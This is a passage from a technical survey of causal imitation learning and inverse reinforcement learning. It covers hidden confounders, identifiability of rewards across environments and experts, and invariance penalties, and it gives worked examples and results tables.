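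On Monday, the only backdoor path runs from Monday's treatment back to the stock, then through Tuesday's treatment to recovery. Once the learner controls Tuesday's treatment, the stock no longer influences it and the path disappears, so on Monday the learner can choose each treatment as often as the doctor did. On Tuesday, one path runs through the lab result and another through the stock and Monday's treatment, so the learner needs both the lab result and Monday's treatment as inputs. A policy that used only the lab result would pick the right dose but sometimes switch drugs.

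The learner must use the previous action here, even though it was the distractor in de Haan's driving tests. Successive actions can be strongly correlated in both cases, so the learner needs the diagram to tell them apart.

### Inferring a reward with a causal diagram

Hidden confounders also mislead IRL when the expert is perfect. Ruan and colleagues describe a driver who hears the horns of other cars, while the drone filming the traffic records no sound. The driver always responds correctly and receives a reward of 1, so the average reward is 1 for every recorded combination of traffic and action. Under ordinary IRL, all actions therefore look equally good, and the resulting policy earns 0.5.

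Their remedy first finds a set of inputs that satisfies the sequential criterion and contains nothing superfluous. With these inputs, the diagram gives a formula for how often any policy would produce each combination of actions $x$ and inputs $z$. The learner then solves

$$\nu^{*} = \min_{\pi}\max_{r}\sum_{x,z} r(x,z)\,\big(\rho(x,z) - \rho_{\pi}(x,z)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of each combination in the expert's data and $\rho_\pi$ is its frequency under the policy. The inner step finds the reward that favours the expert most, and the outer step finds the policy with the smallest shortfall under that reward. If $\nu^{*}$ is zero or negative, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every reward considered. Existing IRL algorithms can solve this problem once they have the right inputs and frequencies.

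Causal cloning can only equal the expert, but causal IRL can do better if the designer knows something about the form of the reward, such as that it always rises with a certain variable. Ruan and colleagues tested this on speeds and accelerations from real motorway recordings, using their own reward function. Causal IRL did best and causal cloning matched the expert, while ordinary IRL and cloning fell short. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) still presents causal cloning as a way to equal an expert and causal IRL as a way to surpass one. The IRL procedure still starts from a causal diagram of the environment.

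### Longer tasks and the price of the diagram

Until recently, these methods handled only short tasks with few variables. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied them to simulated robots that must navigate a maze in up to 2,000 steps. In one task, a four-legged "ant" sees a compass but not its own orientation, which the expert knew. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the ant. The compass is a collider, because orientation and wind both affect it, so the criterion excludes it from the inputs. A learner that uses the compass may learn that the expert turns right when the compass points east, but it cannot detect that an eastward gust caused both.

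The criterion could require a list of inputs that grows with every step if applied exactly. Tagor and colleagues instead solve it for a short window of the task and reuse the result throughout. This is correct if hidden influences last no longer than the window and the causal structure stays the same at every step. In the large ant maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best.

They combined these inputs with two existing algorithms that learn the long-run value of each action. Causal SQIL gives the expert's steps a reward of 1 and the learner's own steps a reward of 0. Causal IQ-Learn fits values that explain the expert's choices, and these values imply a reward. The table gives success rates after the wind changed or, in the humanoid tasks, after the ground tremors changed.

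| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Best method without the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 10.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

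In the ant experiments, the compass almost certainly caused the failures, since each causal method differs from its ordinary counterpart only in its inputs. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the small gaps between the expert, Causal SQIL, causal cloning and the best ordinary method are within the margin of error. Before the wind changed, the ordinary methods scored about as well as the causal ones and sometimes better, because the compass helped under the original wind. The ant's orientation stayed hidden throughout, so the full condition for imitation did not strictly hold, but leaving out the misleading compass still helped.

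Tagor and colleagues knew the diagrams because they had built the environments. For hospital records, someone would have to specify in advance which unrecorded factors influence treatment, recovery or both. If that person left out the arrow from blood pressure to recovery, the test would approve a clone that gives the wrong treatment to 37.5% of patients. The doctors' data can't be used to detect the error, because they fit the diagram with or without the arrow.

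### Noise that the expert did not see either

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate information that only the expert has from noise that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasonal demand and events, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, also change the ticket price. A learner should try to infer the demand but should not copy the effect of the costs.

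Instrumental variables, a technique from economics, can remove the effect of the noise. An instrument is a variable that influences the input to a decision, is unrelated to the noise, and affects the decision only through that input. Suppose a helmsman turns the rudder one degree for each metre the boat has drifted. A gust adds or subtracts one metre of drift and also turns the rudder one degree in the same direction. A minute ago, before the gust, the boat was one metre off course on one side or the other.

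| Drift a minute ago | Gust | Drift now | Recorded rudder angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The rudder angle averages 3 degrees at 2 metres of drift, so a clone learns to turn 1.5 degrees per metre, 50% more than the helmsman intended. The earlier drift can serve as an instrument. When it was +1 metre, the current drift averages +1 metre and the rudder angle averages +1 degree, because the gusts cancel out. Comparing these averages with those for an earlier drift of −1 metre gives the right rule of one degree per metre.

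Shao and colleagues use the same idea with the whole history as the instrument. Let $c_t$ be what only the expert sees, $\epsilon_t$ the noise and $h_t$ the recorded history up to time $t$. The recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, c_t) + \epsilon_t.$$

The learner can't observe $c_t$, so it aims for the expert's average intended action given the history, $\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,c_t) \mid h_t]$. Cloning adds an error, $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_t \mid h_t]$, because the noise has already left traces in the history. If noise loses its influence after $k$ steps, the history up to $t-k$ contains no trace of $\epsilon_t$, and averaging over everything that happened since gives

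$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_{t-k}] = \mathbb{E}[\pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}].$$

Their algorithm, DML-IL, learns to predict the last $k$ steps from the older history and then fits a policy to these predictions. The older history also contains hints about $c_t$. For example, high prices last week suggest that the staff expected strong demand. These hints are most useful while the expert is in control. A learner can't learn anything new about demand from its own past prices alone, just as the learner in Swamy's test couldn't learn which lever was right from its own pulls.

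With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closest to the expert in simulated ticket pricing and three robot control tasks. Cloning performed about as badly as a random policy in ticket pricing, even with access to the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's extra information performed better than cloning but worse than DML-IL. Longer-lasting noise weakened the instrument, and when it lasted 20 steps in the ticket task, DML-IL did little better than the method that only removed the noise.

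The method requires noise that simply adds to the action and has an upper limit on how long it lasts, which the data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues say it isn't suitable for all situations, especially in healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear. It also can't solve the problem in the blood pressure example, which comes entirely from information the doctors had.

### Ranges instead of answers

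When the data don't determine an action's effect, they may still limit it to a range, an approach that statisticians call partial identification. In 2024, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to imitation. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P(a \mid s)$ be how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\tilde R(s,a)$ be the average reward on those occasions. The average reward $R(s,a)$ of always taking $a$ in that state then satisfies

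$$\tilde R(s,a)\,P(a \mid s) \;\le\; R(s,a) \;\le\; \tilde R(s,a)\,P(a \mid s) + 1 - P(a \mid s).$$

When the expert did something else, action $a$ could have earned anything from 0 to 1. In the blood pressure example, suppose a right treatment earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Every recorded treatment was right, so $\tilde R = 1$ for both. The range is 0.25 to 1 for A and 0.75 to 1 for B, and the true values are the lowest in each range, 0.25 and 0.75. A learner that took the records at face value would expect 1 from either treatment.

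Similar ranges apply to the dynamics. Ruan and colleagues prove that if a hidden confounder affects both the reward and the next state, there is always a world that fits the data and in which every policy does worse than the expert. In 1,000 random small problems of this kind, the imitators consistently did worse than the expert. The ranges can still guarantee a minimum level of performance, but not that any policy matches the expert. For example, always giving B is right for at least 75% of patients as long as the mix stays the same.

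If the confounder affects only the reward or only the dynamics, the learner can look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert in the worst world within the range, though it may not find one. In the blood pressure example, only the reward is uncertain, yet the best policy still falls 0.25 short of the expert in the worst case. In a longer task, the policy could sometimes make up such a loss by reaching good states more often than the expert did. Versions of GAIL based on this worst-case search did better than ordinary GAIL and cloning in a driving task with hidden road conditions and in a simulated treatment task that used intensive-care records.

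### Measuring how much may be missing

Benac and colleagues ask a different question: if the experts were nearly always right, how much information must be missing to explain what they did? Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, needs no causal diagram. It gives each trajectory $n$ a set of numbers $z_n$ that stands in for whatever the expert knew about that case, and looks for the smallest such numbers that make the recorded actions look close to optimal:

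$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta} \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \big\lVert a_{nt} - \pi^{*}_{r_\theta}(z_n, x_{nt}) \big\rVert \le \zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded observation, $\theta$ holds the parameters of the reward, and $\zeta$ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. Without further restrictions, the size of $z_n$ would mean nothing, because the learner could shrink it a thousandfold and multiply its weight in the reward by a thousand. So the method allows $z_n$ to change the reward only by raising or lowering bumps of fixed shape, each centred on one region of the observations:

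$$r_\theta(z_n, x, a) = \bar r_\theta(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x, \mu_k)\,(z_n)_{k,a}.$$

The first term is a reward shared by all trajectories, and $\kappa$ is a bump of height 1 around the point $\mu_k$.

In the first phase, the method sets every $z_n$ to zero and runs ordinary IRL, so the shared reward explains as much as the recorded data allow. In the second phase, it freezes that reward and fits the $z_n$, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the policy for $z_n = 0$ close to what it was after the first phase, so any improvement has to come from the perturbations.

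In the blood pressure example, the first phase gives B its advantage of 1.1. To make each recorded treatment 95% likely, the second phase must add about 4.0 to the reward of A for every patient who received A, but only about 1.8 to the reward of B for every patient who received B. The average perturbation is 2.4. If the records had included blood pressure, ordinary IRL could have predicted every treatment, and the second phase would have had almost nothing to add.

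Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks in which a hidden variable determines whether to turn left or right, a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, and 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. In intensive care, the clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Accuracy in the table is the share of expert actions that the fitted policy reproduced. For navigation, it counts only actions where the hidden variable mattered.

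| Task and what the learner observed | Ordinary IRL | With perturbations | Average size of $z_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden variable deciding two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
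| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the perturbations are more informative than the accuracies. The method fits each $z_n$ to the actions of its own trajectory, so high accuracy is expected, and large enough perturbations could encode every action. The sizes vary as a measure of missing information should. Two turns that depend on one hidden variable need a perturbation no larger than a single turn does, while two independent choices need one more than twice as large. In the hospital data, adding variables that barely predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, and adding all the recorded variables reduced it by more than half.

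Sizes are risky to compare between tasks because they depend on the scale of the reward and the number of bumps. It is also unclear what the remaining 5.63 in intensive care consists of. It may reflect bedside observations that never reached the database, but clinicians who disagree or make mistakes would produce the same result, because the method assumes that clinicians were nearly always right. Placing the bumps becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

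The perturbations show where information seems to be missing. When the chemotherapy learner observed only time, ordinary IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large perturbations there. A hospital could use such a result to decide what to start recording, or to be more careful about training a policy on the data. In the navigation tasks, the $z_n$ formed separate groups that matched the hidden variables. But the groups are unlabeled, so in the blood pressure example the method could reveal two kinds of patient without showing that blood pressure distinguishes them. A robot also can't use the method to decide how to treat a new patient, because the method calculates $z_n$ from treatments that an expert has already given.

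## Learning from varied environments and varied experts

In many of the failures so far, more data of the same kind would not have helped the learner, but different data might. Researchers have tried two kinds of variety. In the first, experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics, which can rule out potential shaping because shaping cancels out only under the dynamics it was built for. In the second, the learner keeps different experts' demonstrations separate and looks for what they have in common, which can rule out features that reflect one person's habits. The two solve different problems. Making the mug heavier wouldn't reveal whether the expert is avoiding laptops or spills, and ten experts who follow the same policy at the same desk leave as much room for shaping as one.

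### Two experts in two environments

For the robot that guides a patient's arm left or right, demonstrations in the training environment could not rule out the shaped reward. Suppose the expert also gives demonstrations after the support has shifted, when both movements lead to state L. The expert still usually moves left, whereas the shaped reward predicts moving right almost every time, so a few of these demonstrations are enough to reject the shaped reward.

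Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which two environments settle the reward. Each expert's policy determines the reward once the expert's value function is known. If both experts have the same reward, the two expressions for it must agree in every state and for every action:

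$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[V_1(s')] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[V_2(s')].$$

The policies and the dynamics are known, so these are linear equations in the unknown values $V_1$ and $V_2$. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns. One of them must stay free, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The reward is therefore identifiable, up to that constant, exactly when

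$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and the rank is the number of independent equations. A computer can check this condition directly. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring cell (20% versus 40% of the time).

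The condition fails if the state includes something that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose we add 10 to the reward whenever it rains. The new reward produces the same behaviour as the original in every climate, so no number of experts can rule it out. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't affect the weather.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, for transfer to one particular new environment. Transfer works exactly when the learner could learn nothing more about the reward by watching an expert there. In the arm example, the two sets of demonstrations still allow a potential of 10 on both L and R, which adds 9 to each movement and subtracts 10 on leaving either state. This doesn't matter if the support shifts again and the movements still lead to L or R, in some other arrangement. It does matter if moving right instead ends the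 session immediately, because the robot would then collect the extra 9 without later losing the 10.

In a grid with random wind, demonstrations under four wind distributions were enough for the learner to plan optimally under new ones. The reward still could not be identified, and adding more experts did not help. In a model of how a firm invests, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward, but experts who faced productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour under shocks of size 0.6. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three given features, it recovered the reward exactly.

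### A reversed reward that passes the test

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much this assumption matters using an example with two states, 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second expert's environment, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

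Suppose the learner infers the exact opposite of the true reward, −1 for each step in state 1. The first expert's actions have no effect, so this expert chooses at random, as the reversed reward also predicts. The second expert's actions have almost no effect, so with $\beta = 0.01$ this expert picks the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. The learner would need roughly 200,000 recorded choices to tell with 98% confidence which reward is right. With fewer, both experts look nearly optimal under the reversed reward.

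In the new environment, state 1 is permanent, and the agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1. An expert moves 79% of the time. A robot that plans with the reversed reward moves 4% of the time and loses about 4.81, out of a best possible score of about 16.2 that includes the bonus for varied choices. (The formula that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour print for this environment lets the agent choose in state 1 instead of state 0, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. The dynamics described here reproduce the published 4.81.)

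### Principal angles

The two environments in this example provide almost the same information about the reward because the actions have so little effect in both, even though state 0 is three times as likely in one as in the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how much environments differ in the information they provide about the reward.

For any dynamics, the changes to a reward that amount to potential shaping form a subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. Observing two experts rules out all changes except those that lie in both subspaces. The rank condition holds when the subspaces share only constants, but even then they can nearly coincide. Principal angles measure how close they are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest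 angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and in the two-state example it shrinks towards zero with $\beta$.

With limited data, each expert narrows the reward down to a strip around a line instead of the line itself. The true reward lies where the two strips cross. If they cross at a right angle, the overlap is a small square, but if they are nearly parallel, it is a long, thin diamond. For strips of half-width $w$, the far corner of the diamond is $w/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the centre. The possible loss grows with the square of this distance, which leads to the guarantee for two experts:

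$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the loss under any new dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound 91 times as large.

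For a reward learned from one expert under dynamics $P_0$, the limit on the loss under new dynamics $P$ is

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\right\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers. In this case the largest angle has to be small. An engineer can therefore either train in two environments that differ enough in the second angle, or make sure that the robot's workplace is close to the single training environment in every angle.

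Results from a test in a windy grid matched the theory. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the second angle increased, and the learned reward worked better both in a south wind and in a grid where the actions had switched directions.

These limits are hard to use numerically because their constants can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, the two-expert limit includes the factor $|A|^{2+H}e^{2RH/\tau}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $R$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ is the temperature. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, and $R$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, this factor alone is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results cover the worst case and that it may be possible to improve the constants. For now, the theory is more useful for choosing environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

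### Choosing which environment to show next

A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration from a fixed set. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown.

Their method measures how much a demonstration under dynamics $P$ would reveal by how strongly the best policy there responds to small changes in the weights. A matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ records this for every direction in which the weights could change, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the sum of these matrices over the $k$ rounds so far. The information gain of $P$ is

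$$g_k(P) = \left\lVert \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2} \right\rVert.$$

Suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about the weight on effort but 1 unit about the weight on speed. An environment that provides 10 units about effort has a gain of $10/100 = 0.1$, while one that provides 2 units about speed has a gain of $2/1 = 2$. The learner therefore selects the second environment for a demonstration, even though it provides less information in total.

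The same number also indicates where the learned reward might fail. Once the learner has enough data, the loss in each available environment is at most the gain $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for all of them. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee. But the gain depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so the method first cycles through all the environments until the estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

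After this warm-up, the upper limit on the worst loss across the available environments falls in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of rounds, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. The number of available environments affects how long the warm-up lasts but not this rate. In an environment outside the set, any part of the reward that matters there but doesn't affect behaviour in the available environments adds an error that no amount of data can remove.

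Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. A version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. This fivefold reduction is the largest they report, but the $1/n$ guarantee does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up used a third of its budget on it and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the other squares is worth more than the rest.

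In another test, the learner collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random environments. The researchers then used the reward it had inferred to plan in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the uneven sets, some environments gave nearly the same information and others were very different.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
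| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments made the largest difference in the evenly varied sets, where the order of the demonstrations hardly mattered. Choosing environments carefully helped more when many of them were redundant. In both tests, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy, the opposite of what the classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning predicts.

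These tests used simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly, and each state and action had its own feature, so no feature could be missing. The designer of a household robot would have to list the features, and changing the dynamics cannot make up for a feature the designer leaves out.

### Planning for the destination while learning the reward

Sometimes the learner has data from the environment where it will work, but the expert demonstrated elsewhere. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) solves the equations for inferring the reward and for planning with it in the new environment together, as a single minimax problem. The obvious alternative is to infer the reward from the demonstrations first and then plan with it.

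With unlimited data, the two approaches give the same answer. With limited data, if the learner solves the two sets of equations separately, an error in solving the first carries into the second. The coupled method cancels the first-order effect of that error, so halving a small error of this kind cuts its effect to about a quarter. Both methods still have errors from limited data about the dynamics. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this comparison.

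The method starts from a normalisation that picks one of the shaped rewards, for instance by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, so it does not resolve the ambiguity between them. If the true reward doesn't satisfy that normalisation, the method will estimate the wrong reward more precisely.

### What happens when experts are pooled

IRL programs usually pool all the experts' demonstrations into one dataset. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that pooling introduces additional correlations. Experts who share a goal still have different habits, and the habits of whoever supplied the most demonstrations become the most common in the data.

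Suppose two people carry mugs across the desk. Both keep the liquid clear of electronics on 90% of their trips. The first passes left of a lamp on 90% of trips and the second on 10%, and the first person supplied nine tenths of the demonstrations. In the pooled data, the mug passes left of the lamp on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of trips. If avoiding the electronics and passing left of the lamp are separate choices, maximum-entropy IRL gives "left of the lamp" a weight of $\ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$, compared with 2.2 for protecting the electronics. A robot that learned this reward might spill coffee to stay left of the lamp if a new obstacle forced it to choose between the two.

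Ovinnikov and colleagues describe this as a selection effect and propose recording the source of each demonstration. Sources can differ in their dynamics, starting states or experts' preferences, and the proposed method focuses on preferences. It treats each source as the result of a different intervention on how people produce demonstrations. The part of the reward that stays the same across all sources should then be the shared goal.

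### Invariant risk minimisation

This idea comes from supervised learning, where Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces IRM's best-known example to two clues. A program has to decide whether a handwritten digit is low or high. The digit's shape gives the recorded answer 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour gives the recorded answer 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A program trained on the pooled data follows the colour. In a new environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, that program is also right only 10% of the time, while one that used only shape would still be right 75% of the time.

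IRM looks for a representation $\varphi$ of the input for which a single predictor $w$ is the best one in every environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $L_e$ is the average prediction error in environment $e$. Shape meets the requirement, but colour doesn't, because the best predictor would give colour more weight in one environment than in the other.

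The exact problem is hard to solve, so most programs use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_e(w \cdot \varphi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The derivative is zero if making every prediction a little stronger or weaker wouldn't reduce the error in that environment.

### Comparing each expert with the model

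In maximum-entropy IRL, the corresponding derivative is the expert's average features minus the model's. Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore get a simple penalty for each source $e$:

$$\mathbb{D}_e = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\tau)] \,\big\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary IRL makes this comparison too, but only for the pooled data, where differences between experts can cancel. With the lamp, the pooled model passes on the left 82% of the time, which is 0.08 below the first person's average and 0.72 above the second's. These differences cancel in the pooled data, since $0.9 \times 0.08 - 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0$, so the model meets ordinary IRL's requirement. The penalty instead adds up the squared differences, $0.08^2 + 0.72^2 \approx 0.52$. For "liquid clear of electronics", both differences are zero. The program uses the penalty to train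 the neural network that calculates the features, and leaving the lamp out of those features can reduce the penalty.

Comparing experts reveals only the correlations that differ between them. If both people always passed on the left, the penalty would be zero and the habit would stay in the learned reward. "Avoid laptops" would also stay, as long as nobody carried anything dry.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the penalty in a small grid where three groups of experts took different routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. The groups had 400, 25 and 3 trajectories according to the figure caption, but 40, 10 and 1 according to the text, so the largest group supplied either 93% or 78% of the data. Without the penalty, the learned reward followed the demonstrated routes too closely and partly failed to give a sensible policy. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't fix this.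 With the new penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, and it improved as the penalty became stronger. A second grid, with five groups of 50 trajectories each, gave a similar result, so the effect doesn't depend on unequal groups. The evidence from both grids is mainly a visual comparison of reward maps.

### Tests on simulated walking robots

For larger tasks, Ovinnikov and colleagues added the penalty to adversarial methods, including AIRL. For each of five simulated robots, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations. They then changed the robot's body at random and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives the true reward these policies earned after changes to body mass. The "smoothness penalty" is a standard alternative that stops the learned reward from changing too sharply.

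| Robot | AIRL | AIRL with smoothness penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

They repeated the test with changes to joint range, motor range and friction, and with two other adversarial methods. The invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of the 60 combinations of robot, change and method. This consistency is unlikely to be luck, although many individual differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In the table, for example, the standard deviations for the ant are between 900 and 1,600.

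It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from invariance. On the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty produced most of the improvement without information about sources. Plain AIRL may also have been an unusually weak baseline, because these experiments learned the reward with soft actor-critic, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues blame for poor transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they call this dependence on the task the method's main limitation. Someone with a real robot and no true reward to check against would have no obvious way to choose the strength.

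### Does added noise count as an intervention?

Ovinnikov and colleagues generated the demonstrations for the walking robots from trained policies, adding random noise to the action with a probability of 0.3 at each step, rather than collecting them from people with different habits. The noise is an intervention in a narrow sense, since something outside the expert changes the action. But the method needs interventions that make a distractor more closely related to good behaviour in one source than in another.

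Noise of the same kind in every demonstration doesn't help a learner identify causes. If a robot's arm swing always accompanies its forward motion, random disturbances affect both, and equally in every source, so the sources differ mostly by chance. The noise could still improve the learned reward in unfamiliar situations, because it pushes the robot off its usual path and the demonstrations then show how to recover.

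An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly shuffling the demonstrations among the sources. If the penalty worked just as well after shuffling, invariance would not be the reason it works. The grid experiments are closer to the theory because the groups there really did prefer different routes, but they are much simpler.

### Where invariance fails

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version of IRM can do worse than pooling the data. In their second example, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error.

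| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version checks only whether scaling all the predictions together would help. Its predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors balance in both training environments, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor relies on colour more than the pooled one does. More data doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments. The AIRL version of the reward penalty has the same weakness, since it also tests a single scale factor. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is linear and suggest non-linear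 versions as future work.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. Kamath and colleagues show that a feature's relationship to the answer can be the same everywhere but look different in each sample. For example, a person who keeps liquid clear of electronics on 90% of trips has a recorded average of either 0 or 1 after a single trip. The smallest group in the first grid had one trajectory, or three if the caption is right, so its average is weak evidence of what that group usually does.

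The number of sources also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features always have the same relationship to the answer and others vary between environments. When the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the right one. Twenty irrelevant details would therefore require at least 21 sources, and a camera image contains far more than twenty such details.

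Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the mixture isn't linear, a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM penalty and match the right predictor on nearly all the training data. In environments unlike those in training, however, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data, and it is almost always wrong if the varying correlations reverse. These results concern classification, so they don't prove that a reward penalty fails in the same way. But a low penalty in the training data is weak evidence that the learner has found the shared goal.

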